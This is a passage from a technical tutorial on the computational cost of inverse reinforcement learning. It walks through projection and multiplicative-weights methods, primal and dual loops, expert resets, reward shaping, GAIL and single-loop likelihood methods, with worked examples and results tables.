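$$\bar\mu\;\leftarrow\;\bar\mu+\frac{(\mu-\bar\mu)\cdot(\mu_E-\bar\mu)}{\|\mu-\bar\mu\|^2}\,(\mu-\bar\mu).$$

The projection determines how far to move, so no step size has to be chosen. If the example starts from the policy that always stays, then $\bar\mu=0$ and $w=8.182$. The best policy for this reward always goes, with $\mu=9$. The projection lands exactly on 8.182, and the method stops after one round. The mixture plays "always go" with probability 10/11 and "always stay" with probability 1/11, the same proportions as in the cycle above.

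The final weight is $w=0$, the same uninformative reward as in the worst-case formulation. With $k$ features between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng prove that the method stops after at most

$$O\Big(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\Big)$$

rounds. A second version replaces the first step with a quadratic program, which finds the weights that separate the expert from all earlier policies by the widest margin. On 128 by 128 grids with 64 features, the two versions converged at similar speeds and the projection method was slightly faster. The final mixture never needs more than $k+1$ policies.

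### Multiplicative weights

Syed and Schapire update the reward by multiplication instead of addition. After each round, the algorithm multiplies the weight of feature $i$ by $\beta^{G_i}$, where

$$G_i=\frac{(1-\gamma)(\mu_i-\mu_{E,i})+2}{4},\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{2\log k/T}},$$

and rescales the weights so that they again sum to one. $T$ is the number of rounds, fixed in advance. Since $\beta$ is below one, features on which the learner beats the expert lose weight relative to the others. The next policy is the best one for the new weights, and the output is an equal mixture of all $T$ policies.

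If the two features are "time in A" and "time in B", going is better whenever B has the larger weight. A round of always going shifts the logarithm of the weight ratio slightly towards A, and a round of always staying shifts it back ten times as far. The long-run mixture is again ten rounds of going to one of staying, and the weights stay close to one half each, where the reward is the same in both states.

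The advantage over projection is in the number of rounds, which grows with $\log k$ instead of $k\log k$. If all the other calculations are exact, the learner's return falls short of its guaranteed level by at most $\epsilon$ after

$$T\ge\frac{9\log k}{2\,(\epsilon(1-\gamma)/3)^2}$$

rounds. For $\epsilon=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this is 31,192 rounds with two features and about 311,000 with a thousand. These are worst-case figures, like the step size of 0.001.

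Inexact inner solutions do less harm here than in the entropy-regularised loop. Syed and Schapire show that if each inner policy is within $\epsilon_P$ of optimal, the final guarantee gains an error term proportional to $\epsilon_P$ rather than to its square root. The guarantee is weaker, though, because it covers only the learner's return and not whether the reward is correct. Their method also works without an expert. Setting $\mu_E$ to zero gives the policy with the best worst-case feature total. In the example, this policy splits the ten visits equally between A and B.

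### "Primal" and "dual" as strategies in a game

All these loops are ways of playing a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the reward. At least one player has to remember earlier rounds. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an online essay on Arbital, warns that responding only to the opponent's last move is generally a bad idea. Suppose the reward in the example is 1 when the last policy visited B too seldom and $-1$ when it visited B too often, and the policy is always the best one for the last reward. The policies then alternate between always going and always staying, and they average 4.5 visits to B, far from 8.182.

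The usual remedy is to have one player use a no-regret algorithm, whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Gradient descent and multiplicative weights both have this property. The other player can then simply respond as well as possible in each round. Swamy and colleagues name the two arrangements after the player that learns gradually:

| Strategy | Policy | Reward |
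|---|---|---|
| Primal | No-regret updates | Best response |
| Dual | Best response, with an entropy bonus | No-regret updates |

These names agree with the Lagrangian ones, where the policy's visits are the primal variables and the reward is the dual variable. If the policy is a best response to every reward, we can eliminate the policy, and the reward player minimises the dual function $g$, as in Ziebart and colleagues' loop. If the reward is a best response to every policy, we can eliminate the reward, and the policy player minimises the mismatch penalty from the previous section minus the entropy. A "primal" algorithm in the game sense therefore works on the primal problem, but with a penalty in place of the exact matching constraint.

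*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) gives a primal loop in which each policy is soft-optimal for the average of all past rewards. In the example, if $\theta$ is limited to values between $-1$ and 1 and starts at 1, the best response is always $-1$ or 1. No single reward is informative, so a program that runs a primal loop and keeps only the last reward loses the answer. The averages are 1, 0, 0.333, 0.5, 0.6, 0.667, 0.714, 0.5 and so on, and they approach $\log 2$ because the average rises whenever it is below this value and falls whenever it is above.

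The literature does not apply the labels consistently. Swamy and colleagues' 2021 paper classes Abbeel and Ng's method as dual and generative adversarial imitation learning as primal. The 2023 paper lists Syed and Schapire's algorithm as primal, and Swamy's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Efficient Interactive Learning*, keeps this label. But in Syed and Schapire's pseudocode, the reward weights follow the no-regret rule and the policy is a best response, which makes the algorithm dual by the definition above. When both players take small gradient steps, the label depends on their relative speed. Swamy and colleagues call one of their own algorithms primal because they give the reward player the higher learning rate, which keeps it close to a best response.

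As Swamy and colleagues point out, primal and dual loops alike solve a full reinforcement learning problem in every round.

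## Counting the cost of the inner problem

The total cost of a primal or dual loop is roughly

$$\text{number of outer steps}\;\times\;\text{cost of one inner solution}.$$

Most methods still use such a loop. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of getting a training signal for the reward directly from demonstrations.

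In the two-state process, each inner solution means solving one equation in one unknown. In larger problems, the inner solution takes most of the work, and the amount depends on whether the analyst knows the transition probabilities. Computing time is the limit when they are known; otherwise the learner has to try actions out, and the limit is usually the number of interactions with the environment.

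### Sweeps, states and grid points

One sweep of soft value iteration updates every state-action pair once, and each update averages over the possible next states. If each pair has $b$ possible next states, a sweep takes $|S|\times|A|\times b$ elementary steps. Each sweep multiplies the largest error in the values by at most $\gamma$, so reducing the error a thousandfold takes at most $\log 1000/\log(1/\gamma)$ sweeps, rounded up.

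| Discount factor | Average length of the process | Sweeps for a thousandfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 31 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 135 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 688 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 69,075 |

The number of sweeps grows in proportion to the length of the process, which is manageable, but the number of states is a bigger problem. Value iteration needs a finite table, so the analyst has to replace a continuous state with a grid. As Kang explains, a grid with spacing $h$ in $d$ dimensions has on the order of $h^{-d}$ points, so its size grows exponentially with $d$, which is known as the curse of dimensionality.

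If a vehicle's state consists of three position coordinates and three velocities, each with 10 grid points, there are $10^6$ states. With five actions and one successor for each, a sweep takes 5 million updates, and 688 sweeps take 3.4 billion. Over 200 outer steps, the total is about $7\times10^{11}$ updates. The next table gives the running time on a machine that performs a billion updates per second, with one assumption changed at a time.

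| Case | Updates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| As described, $\gamma=0.99$ | $6.9\times10^{11}$ | 11 minutes |
| $\gamma=0.9$ | $6.6\times10^{10}$ | 1 minute |
| 20 grid points per dimension | $4.4\times10^{13}$ | 12 hours |
| Three possible successors per dimension, so $3^6=729$ in all | $5.0\times10^{14}$ | 6 days |
| 10 dimensions | $6.9\times10^{15}$ | 80 days |

The forward pass that computes the learner's visits roughly doubles these figures, because its error also shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ per sweep. In ten dimensions, memory is also a constraint, since a table of $10^{10}$ values takes 80 gigabytes. Kang lists several ways to shrink the table, including merging similar states and approximating the values with a neural network, but concludes that they do not change the exponential scaling.

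The sweep counts can overstate how many sweeps an accurate policy needs, because a softmax depends only on differences between values. In the two-state process with $\theta=1$, six sweeps starting from zero give $V(A)=4.18$, less than half the true value of 9.490. Yet the probability of going is already 0.612, compared with 0.613 in the limit, because almost all of the remaining error is the same in A and B and cancels. The policy does not converge early in a long corridor with a reward at the far end, because each sweep carries the effect of the reward back by only one state.

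Reusing the values from the previous outer step also helps. If an outer step changes every reward by at most $\delta$, the soft values change by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the old values are off by at most 1, and 459 sweeps reduce the error to 0.01. A fresh start with an initial error of 100 would take 917 sweeps. Reusing the values halves the number of sweeps in this case but does not reduce the size of the table.

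All of this assumes the transition probabilities are known. Kang notes that if the analyst first estimates them from data, errors in the estimates carry over into the values.

### The nested fixed point in economics

Economists have used the same loop since the 1980s. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) wanted to infer the costs behind the engine replacement decisions of Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. An outer loop adjusts the cost parameters to maximise the probability of the observed decisions. For each set of parameters, an inner loop solves the Bellman equation. Rust called this method the nested fixed-point algorithm because the solution is a fixed point, a set of values that the Bellman update leaves unchanged. With Gumbel-distributed private shocks, the inner equation is the soft Bellman equation.

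A discount factor close to 1 makes this inner problem slow to solve, even though the model is small. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, recounts that Rust rejected a monthly discount factor of 0, under which Zurcher would ignore the future, in favour of 0.9999. At that value, plain soft value iteration needs 69,075 sweeps to reduce the error a thousandfold.

Rust therefore used a hybrid. *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation* (Khwaja and Srivastava, 2026) describes his inner loop as starting with value iteration and switching to Newton steps once the values are close to the fixed point. A Newton step computes the exact value of the current policy by solving a system of linear equations, one for each state, and the next policy is the softmax for those values. In the two-state process with $\theta=1$, two such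 steps starting from zero bring $V(A)$ to within 0.0004 of its true value, while value iteration needs nearly a hundred sweeps to get as close.

Newton steps work well when there are few states. With 100 mileage bins, solving the linear system takes less than a million operations, while 69,075 sweeps over 100 states and two actions take about 14 million updates. With a million states, a general-purpose solver would need about $10^{18}$ operations per step, unless it could exploit the many zeros in the transition matrix. The choice of method also matters less when the discount factor is low. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) finds hardly any difference between methods at a discount factor of 0.8, where 31 sweeps are enough.

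In *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Oğuz and Bray (2026) count one additional fixed point per parameter for the gradient of the likelihood, because the gradient depends on how every state's value responds to that parameter. Second derivatives require another $t(t+1)/2$ fixed points for $t$ parameters. With ten parameters, the gradient adds 10 fixed points and the second derivatives add 55. With a thousand parameters, these numbers rise to 1,000 and 500,500.

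The dual loop avoids the cost per parameter. One forward pass gives the learner's visits, and the visits give every component of the dual's gradient at once, however many parameters the reward has. (The likelihood's gradient allows the same saving, if a program solves one transposed linear system instead of one system per parameter.)

Each update of the reward still requires at least one Bellman solution, which adds up to a lot of computation if the reward is a neural network that needs many thousands of updates. Oğuz and Bray solve a batch of fixed points in advance and report that this cuts the time between updates from hours to seconds. Other economists avoid the nesting by estimating choice probabilities first or by imposing the Bellman equation as a constraint.

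### Exploring an unknown environment

Without a model, the learner sees a reward only after reaching the state that gives it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy and colleagues prove that the standard loop therefore needs on the order of $|A|^T$ interactions in some $T$-step environments to find a policy whose return falls short of the expert's by at most half the maximum return.

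The construction is a tree. The learner starts at the root, picks one of $|A|$ branches at each step and reaches a leaf after $T$ steps. The expert always takes the leftmost branch. Every reward function in the class is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else, and the true reward is 1 at the expert's leaf. A policy is a path to a leaf, so one that misses the expert's leaf receives no reward.

In the dual loop, each round produces a new reward, and the learner has to search the leaves until it finds the rewarded one. With two actions and 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 leaves. In the primal loop, the learner responds to the average of all past rewards, so several leaves may be rewarded. The reward player can choose the same leaf more than once, so these rewards may differ in size, and the learner still has to visit all of these leaves to find the best one.

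The bound is a worst case, and the tree is unusually hard to search. The tree has about as many states as the bound has interactions, so even a planner with a perfect model would need a very long sweep. Small rewards for partial progress would also shorten the search. The example is persuasive because behavioural cloning solves it with a single demonstration, which shows the whole path. The loop does so badly only because its policy search does not use the demonstration.

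*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) argues that smaller policy updates do not remove the difficulty. A method such as generative adversarial imitation learning takes only a small policy step each round, but it still has to find the rewarding states at least once, while the reward keeps shifting away from the states the learner has just found.

### Restarting from the expert's states

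Swamy and colleagues start the learner in states that the expert visited in the demonstrations. In the binary tree, the learner first starts one step before the expert's leaf and tries both actions. It then starts two steps before the leaf, tries both actions there and follows the policy it has already learned for the last step. Working back to the root this way takes 40 attempts for a tree of 20 steps, compared with about a million when every attempt starts at the root.

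Their first algorithm, Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP), turns this into a general method. It trains a separate policy for each time step, starting with the last. At step $t$ it does the following:

1. Draw a state from those the expert visited at time $t$ and place the learner there.
2. Take a random action, then follow the policies already trained for the later steps until the task ends.
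3. After many such runs, choose the policy for step $t$ that has the smallest gap to the expert under the least favourable reward in the class.

Training many policies becomes a burden in long tasks, so No-Regret Moment Matching (NRMM) trains only one. It draws a time at random, places the learner in a state that the expert visited at that time, takes a random action and follows the current policy to the end. It then picks the reward that best separates the expert from the current policy and uses it to score the recorded runs. The next policy is trained to choose the best-scoring actions across all the data collected so far, with an entropy bonus.

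With probability at least $1-\delta$, either algorithm reaches a training error of at most $\epsilon$ in a given iteration after

$$O\Big(\frac{T^3|A|^2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal R|}{\delta}\Big)$$

interactions, where $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal R|$ are the numbers of policies and rewards in the two classes. The bound comes from a standard sampling argument. The algorithm has to estimate a payoff for every combination of policy and reward. Correcting for the random first action lets each sampled payoff range up to about $T|A|$, so the required number of runs grows with the square of this range. Each run lasts up to $T$ steps, which supplies the third factor of $T$.

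A polynomial bound can still be large. For the binary tree with $\epsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and the hidden constant set to 1, the bound for MMDP over its $T$ iterations is about $2\times10^9$ interactions at 20 steps, far more than the tree's million leaves. At 50 steps the bound is $1.8\times10^{11}$, while the tree has $1.1\times10^{15}$ leaves. The guarantee is therefore useful for long tasks, although the 40 attempts above suggest that it is very loose.

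#### Keeping up with the expert is enough

Resets make the policy search local, so the learner finds good actions near the expert's path but may miss a much better policy elsewhere. This seems to be a problem for the dual loop, whose inner step is supposed to return the best policy for the current reward. In the tree, for instance, the reward may be at a leaf far from the expert's, where a learner restarted on the expert's path will never find it.

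But the expert earns nothing under that reward either. Swamy and colleagues prove that the loop works as long as each policy does about as well as the expert under the current reward, although an earlier draft of their paper had concluded that it does not. Ren and colleagues weaken the condition further by requiring this only on average over the rounds.

In the two-state process without entropy, when $\theta=1$, a policy that always goes earns 9 and the expert earns 8.182, so any policy that goes with probability at least 0.5 is good enough. When $\theta$ is negative, any policy that goes with probability at most 0.5 is good enough. A policy that goes exactly half the time therefore satisfies the condition under every reward. If the learner used this policy in every round, it would match the expert's visits at any $\theta$, and the loop would stop at the initial $\theta$. As with Syed and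 Schapire's method, the guarantee applies to the policy's return, not to the learned reward.

#### Errors that grow with the square of the horizon

If the average training error is $\bar\epsilon$, a policy from MMDP or NRMM may fall short of the expert by as much as $\bar\epsilon T^2$. Swamy and colleagues show that this bound cannot be improved in general, using an environment where one wrong action at the start sends the learner over a cliff and costs 1 on every step after that.

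Suppose the task has $T=100$ steps and the learner takes the wrong first action with probability 0.1 but is perfect from every later state that the expert visits. Its expected loss is about 10. Since 99 of the 100 training problems have zero error, the average training error is only 0.001, and multiplying it by $T^2$ gives the loss, $0.001\times100^2=10$. If the learner always began at the true start, its measured error would be 0.1, a hundred times larger, and training would be much more likely to correct the mistake. Standard inverse reinforcement learning always starts there, so its shortfall is only proportional to $T$ for a given training error.

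Behavioural cloning has the same quadratic bound and requires no interaction, but one advantage of resets is that the learner experiences the consequences of its later mistakes. Suppose there are three parallel rows, the expert always stays in the middle one, and there is a reward of 1 per step for being in the top two. The learner's second move slips down a row with probability 0.1. A clone goes straight on its first move, like the expert, so a slip on the second leaves it in the bottom row for the rest of the task. Over 100 steps, its average loss is 9.9. MMDP trains the first move with the flawed second move already in place, so it learns to move up first. A slip then returns it to the middle row, and the loss is zero.

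### Mixing expert resets with ordinary starts

Fast Inverted Loop Training via Expert Resets (FILTER) starts each run in an expert state with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise follows the current policy from the usual start. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives NRMM, and $\alpha=0$ gives essentially the standard loop. The shortfall is at most the smaller of $\bar\epsilon T^2$ and $\bar\epsilon_{RL}T$, where $\bar\epsilon_{RL}$ is the average error measured from the usual start. This bound does not determine how well a mixture works, because a small average error over both kinds of start does not imply a small error on either one.

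The case for FILTER is therefore mainly experimental. Swamy and colleagues tested it on three simulated walking and running tasks and two large mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross. On the walking and running tasks, every method had 25 demonstrations, and the environment sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one. Without these disturbances, behavioural cloning would have matched the expert. Averaged over 10 random seeds, FILTER found good policies with fewer interactions than a strengthened version of generative adversarial imitation learning on four of the five tasks. It also beat cloning on those four.

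The best proportion of expert resets depended on the task. For walking and running, using them half the time worked better than using them every time, perhaps because the learner also has to practise getting up to speed. In the mazes, where the main difficulty is finding the way, using them every time worked better. Swamy and colleagues did not run MMDP, which would have needed up to 1,000 separate policies.

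These experiments also show that practical methods stop far short of solving every inner problem. Each round on the walking and running tasks used 5,000 interactions, while training an expert with a known reward took a million.

Ren and colleagues report that FILTER's strongest maze scores relied on training the policy with the expert's recorded actions as well as on expert resets. In their test on a large maze, FILTER without this addition scored zero, so expert resets alone do not explain the original success.

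### Later work on expert data

Resets require a simulator that can start in any chosen state, so they cannot be done on a physical robot. Ren and colleagues offer two alternatives. HyPE (Hybrid Policy Emulation) trains the learner's action values on a mixture of the learner's data and the expert's, so these values account for good states before the learner has reached them. HyPER fits a model of the environment to the same mixture and performs the resets inside the model.

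On simulated walking tasks with 64 demonstrations, HyPE and HyPER approached the expert's performance faster than the alternatives, including FILTER. HyPER used 150,000 interactions, while the model-free methods used a million. In the large maze, HyPE made some progress but did not match cloning. With real resets added, HyPE outperformed cloning, and HyPER reached cloning's score with about a tenth of the interactions that HyPE with resets needed. Ren and colleagues recommend FILTER when arbitrary resets are possible, HyPER when the dynamics are easy to model, and HyPE otherwise.

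Simpler uses of expert data also help. Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, add the expert's transitions to the learner's memory and use the expert's next actions when estimating values. On four simulated tasks, their method reached 70% of the expert's performance 2.13 to 18 times faster than a maximum-entropy baseline. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also finds large gains from adding expert data. It argues that a low reward away from the expert's path does not prevent wasted exploration, because the learner has to visit those states to discover that the reward is low. It therefore recommends pessimism in the learner's action values instead of in the reward, to keep the learner near the states that the expert visits.

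All these methods work best when the learner can do what the expert did. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that cannot, such as a robot with weaker joints than the person it imitates. A humanoid might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never be able to reach that point, so the training from there is wasted. It might also reach a state the expert visited but be unable to continue as the expert did.

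Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee an efficient search in this setting. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound under which the number of queries can grow as $2^T$, even if the learner can ask for the expert's value of any action. They then identify a condition that makes the problem tractable. Let $\epsilon_\Pi$ measure how much improvement the learner's limited policies miss at the expert's states, in the worst case over policies and rewards. With unlimited expert data, the shortfall of their algorithm, GUITAR, is at most

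$$T\epsilon_\Pi+T^2\epsilon+T\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{n}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error of the policy search and $n$ is the number of outer steps. More interaction reduces the middle term and more outer steps reduce the last. Neither affects the first, which reflects what the learner is physically or computationally unable to do.

They recommend widening the set of starting states to include ones the learner can reach, for example from recordings of a similar robot performing the task badly. This helps if the recordings cover the states the best achievable policy would visit. In their experiments, including one in a maze where a barrier blocks the expert's route, these starting states worked better than the expert's own. The original idea of practising from the expert's states therefore works well only if the learner can follow a similar path.

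### Settings where the inner problem is cheap

These difficulties do not arise in many applications. The simplest are problems with small state tables. On a 20 by 20 grid with five actions per state, each with one successor, 200 outer steps of 66 sweeps require 26 million updates, which take a fraction of a second on the machine assumed above. Tasks of fixed length are also convenient because they need only one backward sweep.

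Linear dynamics with a quadratic cost need no grid, because the value function is also quadratic and a small matrix describes it. For a drone with 12 state variables, a grid with 10 points per variable would have $10^{12}$ states, while a symmetric 12 by 12 matrix has 78 distinct entries. Each step of the matrix recursion takes a few thousand multiplications. The outer loop still repeats this calculation, but *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the repeated solutions with a single convex program.

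Fast planners help when only the route from the current state matters. Swamy and colleagues mention highly optimised planners and methods for computing optimal controllers as efficient inner solvers. Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use model predictive path integral control, which samples many action sequences around the current plan and gives more weight to the lower-cost ones. The amount of computation depends on the number and length of the samples instead of the size of a grid, so the method is fast enough to update the cost function and the policy after each new observation of the expert. But such a planner needs a model and can miss a good route that lies far from all its samples.

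### What reward shaping could save

Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. This leaves the best policy unchanged but can make rewards arrive earlier. In the binary tree, with no discounting, let $\Phi$ be 1 at every node on the path to the rewarded leaf and 0 elsewhere. A step off the path then gives an immediate reward of $-1$, so the learner can find the right path with at most two attempts per level instead of searching the leaves.

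Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, look for a potential that makes the inner problem easier. They start from a bound on how far ahead a learner has to plan and derive

$$\Phi(s)=\tfrac12\Big(\max_a Q^{\text{rand}}(s,a)+V^*(s)\Big),$$

where $V^*$ is the optimal value under the unshaped reward and $Q^{\text{rand}}$ is the value of taking an action and behaving randomly afterwards. They tested this on a 5 by 5 grid with deep Q-learning, a standard method that estimates action values with a neural network. Averaged over 500 training runs of 50,000 steps each, the learner found the optimal policy faster with the shaped reward than with the original. With a reward recovered by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, it got stuck before reaching the goal, although that reward had the same optimal policy.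 Two rewards that explain an expert equally well can therefore make very different inner problems.

The formula requires $V^*$, but anyone who knows $V^*$ and the dynamics has already solved the inner problem. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge this and present the experiment as a proof of concept. They suggest that a future algorithm could update the potential from its current value estimates as the reward changes.

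Shaping the reward with $\Phi$ might save a great deal of work for a learner that explores, but for soft value iteration with a known model it would save nothing beyond what reusing the old values already does. Running the iteration from zero on the shaped reward and then adding $\Phi$ back gives exactly the same values as running it from $\Phi$ on the original reward.

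## Solving the inner problem only partly

Most practical methods update the reward before they have fully solved the inner problem, alternating between small improvements to the policy and to the reward. Each round then takes much less computation, but the gradient formula for the dual holds only if the policy is soft-optimal for the current reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning avoids this problem by directly reducing the mismatch between the policy's visits and the expert's, without minimising the dual. Single-loop likelihood methods use an inexact gradient and change the reward slowly enough for the policy to stay close to soft-optimal. Trust-region dual ascent changes the reward to fit the partly optimised policy.

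### Adversarial imitation

Ho and Ermon wanted a method that would work with neural networks in large environments. They used the objective that Proposition 3.2 gives for their regulariser $\psi_{GA}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's visits and the expert's. One network represents the policy and another represents the classifier $D(s,a)$, the estimated probability that a pair came from the learner. Each round of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) has three steps:

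1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Take one gradient step on the classifier, so that it separates these pairs from the expert's a little better.
3. Take one policy step that lowers the expected total of the cost $\log D(s,a)$.

For the third step they used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

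If the method fits the classifier fully in every round, a small enough policy step brings the learner's visits closer to the expert's. The argument is the same as for the gradient of the dual, with the two players swapped. When the classifier is the best response to the current policy, its change with the policy contributes nothing to the gradient, so the policy gradient for the cost $\log D$ is the gradient of the divergence. With a single classifier step per round, this holds only approximately.

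#### The original experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. They trained the experts with TRPO on the true cost and recorded trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and two methods with linear cost classes, one based on Abbeel and Ng's objective and one on Syed and Schapire's. GAIL and the two linear methods had the same amount of interaction with the environment.

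On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, whatever the number of demonstrations. On the humanoid it matched the expert with every data set, while cloning never exceeded 60%. On Reacher, a simple arm-reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.001 slightly improved GAIL's results there.

GAIL reduced the number of demonstrations needed, but it still took about as many interactions as TRPO had used to train the expert from the true cost. A dual loop that solved a problem of this size in every round would use far more. Ho and Ermon suggested starting from a cloned policy to speed up learning.

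#### Why the reward is local

The classifier's output is a useful reward only near the policy that produced it. Suppose the learner in the two-state process goes with probability 0.165, and the reward is $-\log D$ for a fully fitted classifier. Staying then earns 0.239, while going earns 0.863, as does each step in B. Under this reward the learner does better by going more often, which is the correct change.

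If the program solved this inner problem fully, without an entropy bonus, the learner would always go. The next classifier's training data would then show the expert staying but never the learner, so the classifier would assign an unlimited reward to staying. The learner would respond by staying as much as possible, and the classifier after that would assign an unlimited reward to going. The method therefore needs the small policy step, and more work on each inner problem would make the method worse.

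Once the learner matches the expert, the classifier's output carries no information, so there is no reason to expect a new policy trained on the last classifier to behave like the expert.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) tried to obtain a reusable reward from the same kind of training. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), uses a classifier of the form

$$\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(a|s)},\qquad f=g(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s),$$

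which here gives the probability that a pair came from the expert. The function $g$ is the recovered reward, and $h$ is there to absorb potential shaping. AIRL still updates the policy only partly in each round.

#### Why training can be unstable

In GAIL, the policy and the classifier each improve against the current version of the other, which is about to change. If the classifier learns too slowly, the policy keeps optimising an outdated reward. If it learns too quickly, it separates the expert's data from the policy's almost perfectly, and its output becomes nearly flat on either side of a sharp boundary, which gives the policy little slope to follow. How fast the classifier should learn relative to the policy depends on the task.

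Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, modelled training as a system of differential equations. They prove that with an entropy bonus, a perfect match is not an equilibrium, because the bonus pulls the policy away from the expert's, as in the earlier two-state process. This explains a bias in the learned policy, but it can't explain oscillations in runs without an entropy bonus. Ho and Ermon ran most of their experiments without one.

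To stabilise training, Luo and colleagues add a penalty of $\tfrac k2\,(D-\tfrac12)^2$ to the classifier's objective, which discourages confident answers. Their convergence proof applies only to one-step trajectories and requires a correction to the policy's objective. That correction contains the expert's unknown action probabilities, so the practical version omits it and has no convergence guarantee.

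Even so, with four demonstrations and five random seeds, adding the penalty to a more recent variant of GAIL made training converge about five times faster on a hopping robot and twice as fast on a running one. It also cut the oscillations on a four-legged robot (Ant) roughly tenfold. Adding it to the original GAIL raised the average return on Ant from 2,087 to 2,411 (the expert's was 2,408) and reduced the standard deviation from 187 to 21.

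### One policy step for each reward step

The maximum-likelihood method of Zeng and colleagues keeps an explicit reward $r_\theta$ and an approximate version of the dual gradient. In each round, it does the following:

1. Compute the soft action values $Q$ of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Replace the policy with the softmax of these values, $\pi(a|s)\propto e^{Q(s,a)}$.
3. Sample one trajectory from the expert's data and one from the new policy.
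4. Add up $\gamma^t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)$ along each trajectory, and move $\theta$ by $\alpha$ times the expert's total minus the learner's.

The first two steps are one round of soft policy iteration, which is also the Newton step from Rust's hybrid inner loop. The values in step 1 are those of the current policy, not the best one, so the new policy is usually not soft-optimal for $r_\theta$.

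In the two-state process, with exact expectations instead of sampled trajectories, the policy catches up almost immediately. The run below starts from $\theta=0$ and a uniformly random policy, with a step size of 0.1.

| Step | $\theta$ | Chance of "go" after one policy step | Soft-optimal chance for this $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.243 | 0.165 |
| 1 | 0.132 | 0.233 | 0.232 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.314 | 0.305 |
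| 3 | 0.353 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| 4 | 0.414 | 0.376 | 0.375 |

After five steps $\theta$ is 0.460, compared with 0.485 for the loop that solves every inner problem exactly.

#### Two time scales

The proof follows the policy's lag from round to round. Let $e_k$ be the largest error in the action values at round $k$, compared with those of the soft-optimal policy. One round of policy iteration shrinks the old error by a factor of $\gamma$, and the change in the reward adds a new one:

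$$e_k\;\le\;\gamma\,e_{k-1}+\frac{2L_r}{1-\gamma}\,\|\theta_k-\theta_{k-1}\|,$$

where $L_r$ is the largest norm that the gradient of the reward can have. The log-probabilities of the actions are off by at most $2e_k$.

If every reward step has length $\delta$, the error settles at or below $2L_r\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. For $L_r=1$, this bound is $200\,\delta$ at $\gamma=0.9$ and $20{,}000\,\delta$ at $\gamma=0.99$. These are worst-case figures, but they show why a long horizon calls for small reward steps. The policy can change on a fast time scale because its error shrinks geometrically, but the reward has to change on a slow one.

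Zeng and colleagues set the step size to $\alpha_0/\sqrt K$ for a run of $K$ rounds. Both the average lag in the log-probabilities and the average squared length of the likelihood's gradient then fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$. Getting this squared length below $\epsilon$ on average takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ rounds. Halving the gradient's length therefore takes sixteen times as many rounds, because its square must fall by a factor of four.

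The result guarantees only an approximate stationary point when the reward is a neural network. If the reward is linear and data is unlimited, any stationary point is a global optimum because of the concavity result described earlier.

The theorem assumes that the reward has a bounded gradient that changes smoothly with $\theta$. It also assumes that, under every policy, the process can get from any state to any other and the effect of its starting state shrinks at a geometric rate. The two-state process violates the second assumption because it cannot return from B, but the loop still works there.

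Although the algorithm is called "single-loop", step 1 takes extra computation because it requires the exact value of the current policy in every state. In their experiments, Zeng and colleagues replaced this step with ten episodes of training by soft actor-critic, a standard method for reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. The theorem does not cover this version, which also reused the networks from the previous round and estimated the gradient from five trajectories.

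#### Results

Each task came with a single expert trajectory. The table gives the average return over six random seeds. The f-IRL method also alternates between updating the reward and the policy, but it has no convergence proof, and its rewards can depend only on the state.

| Task | GAIL | f-IRL | Single-loop likelihood (better of two versions) | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,816 | 3,075 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
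| Half-Cheetah | 3,302 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 1,113 | 4,464 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 1,154 | 4,572 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 3,016 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,351 |

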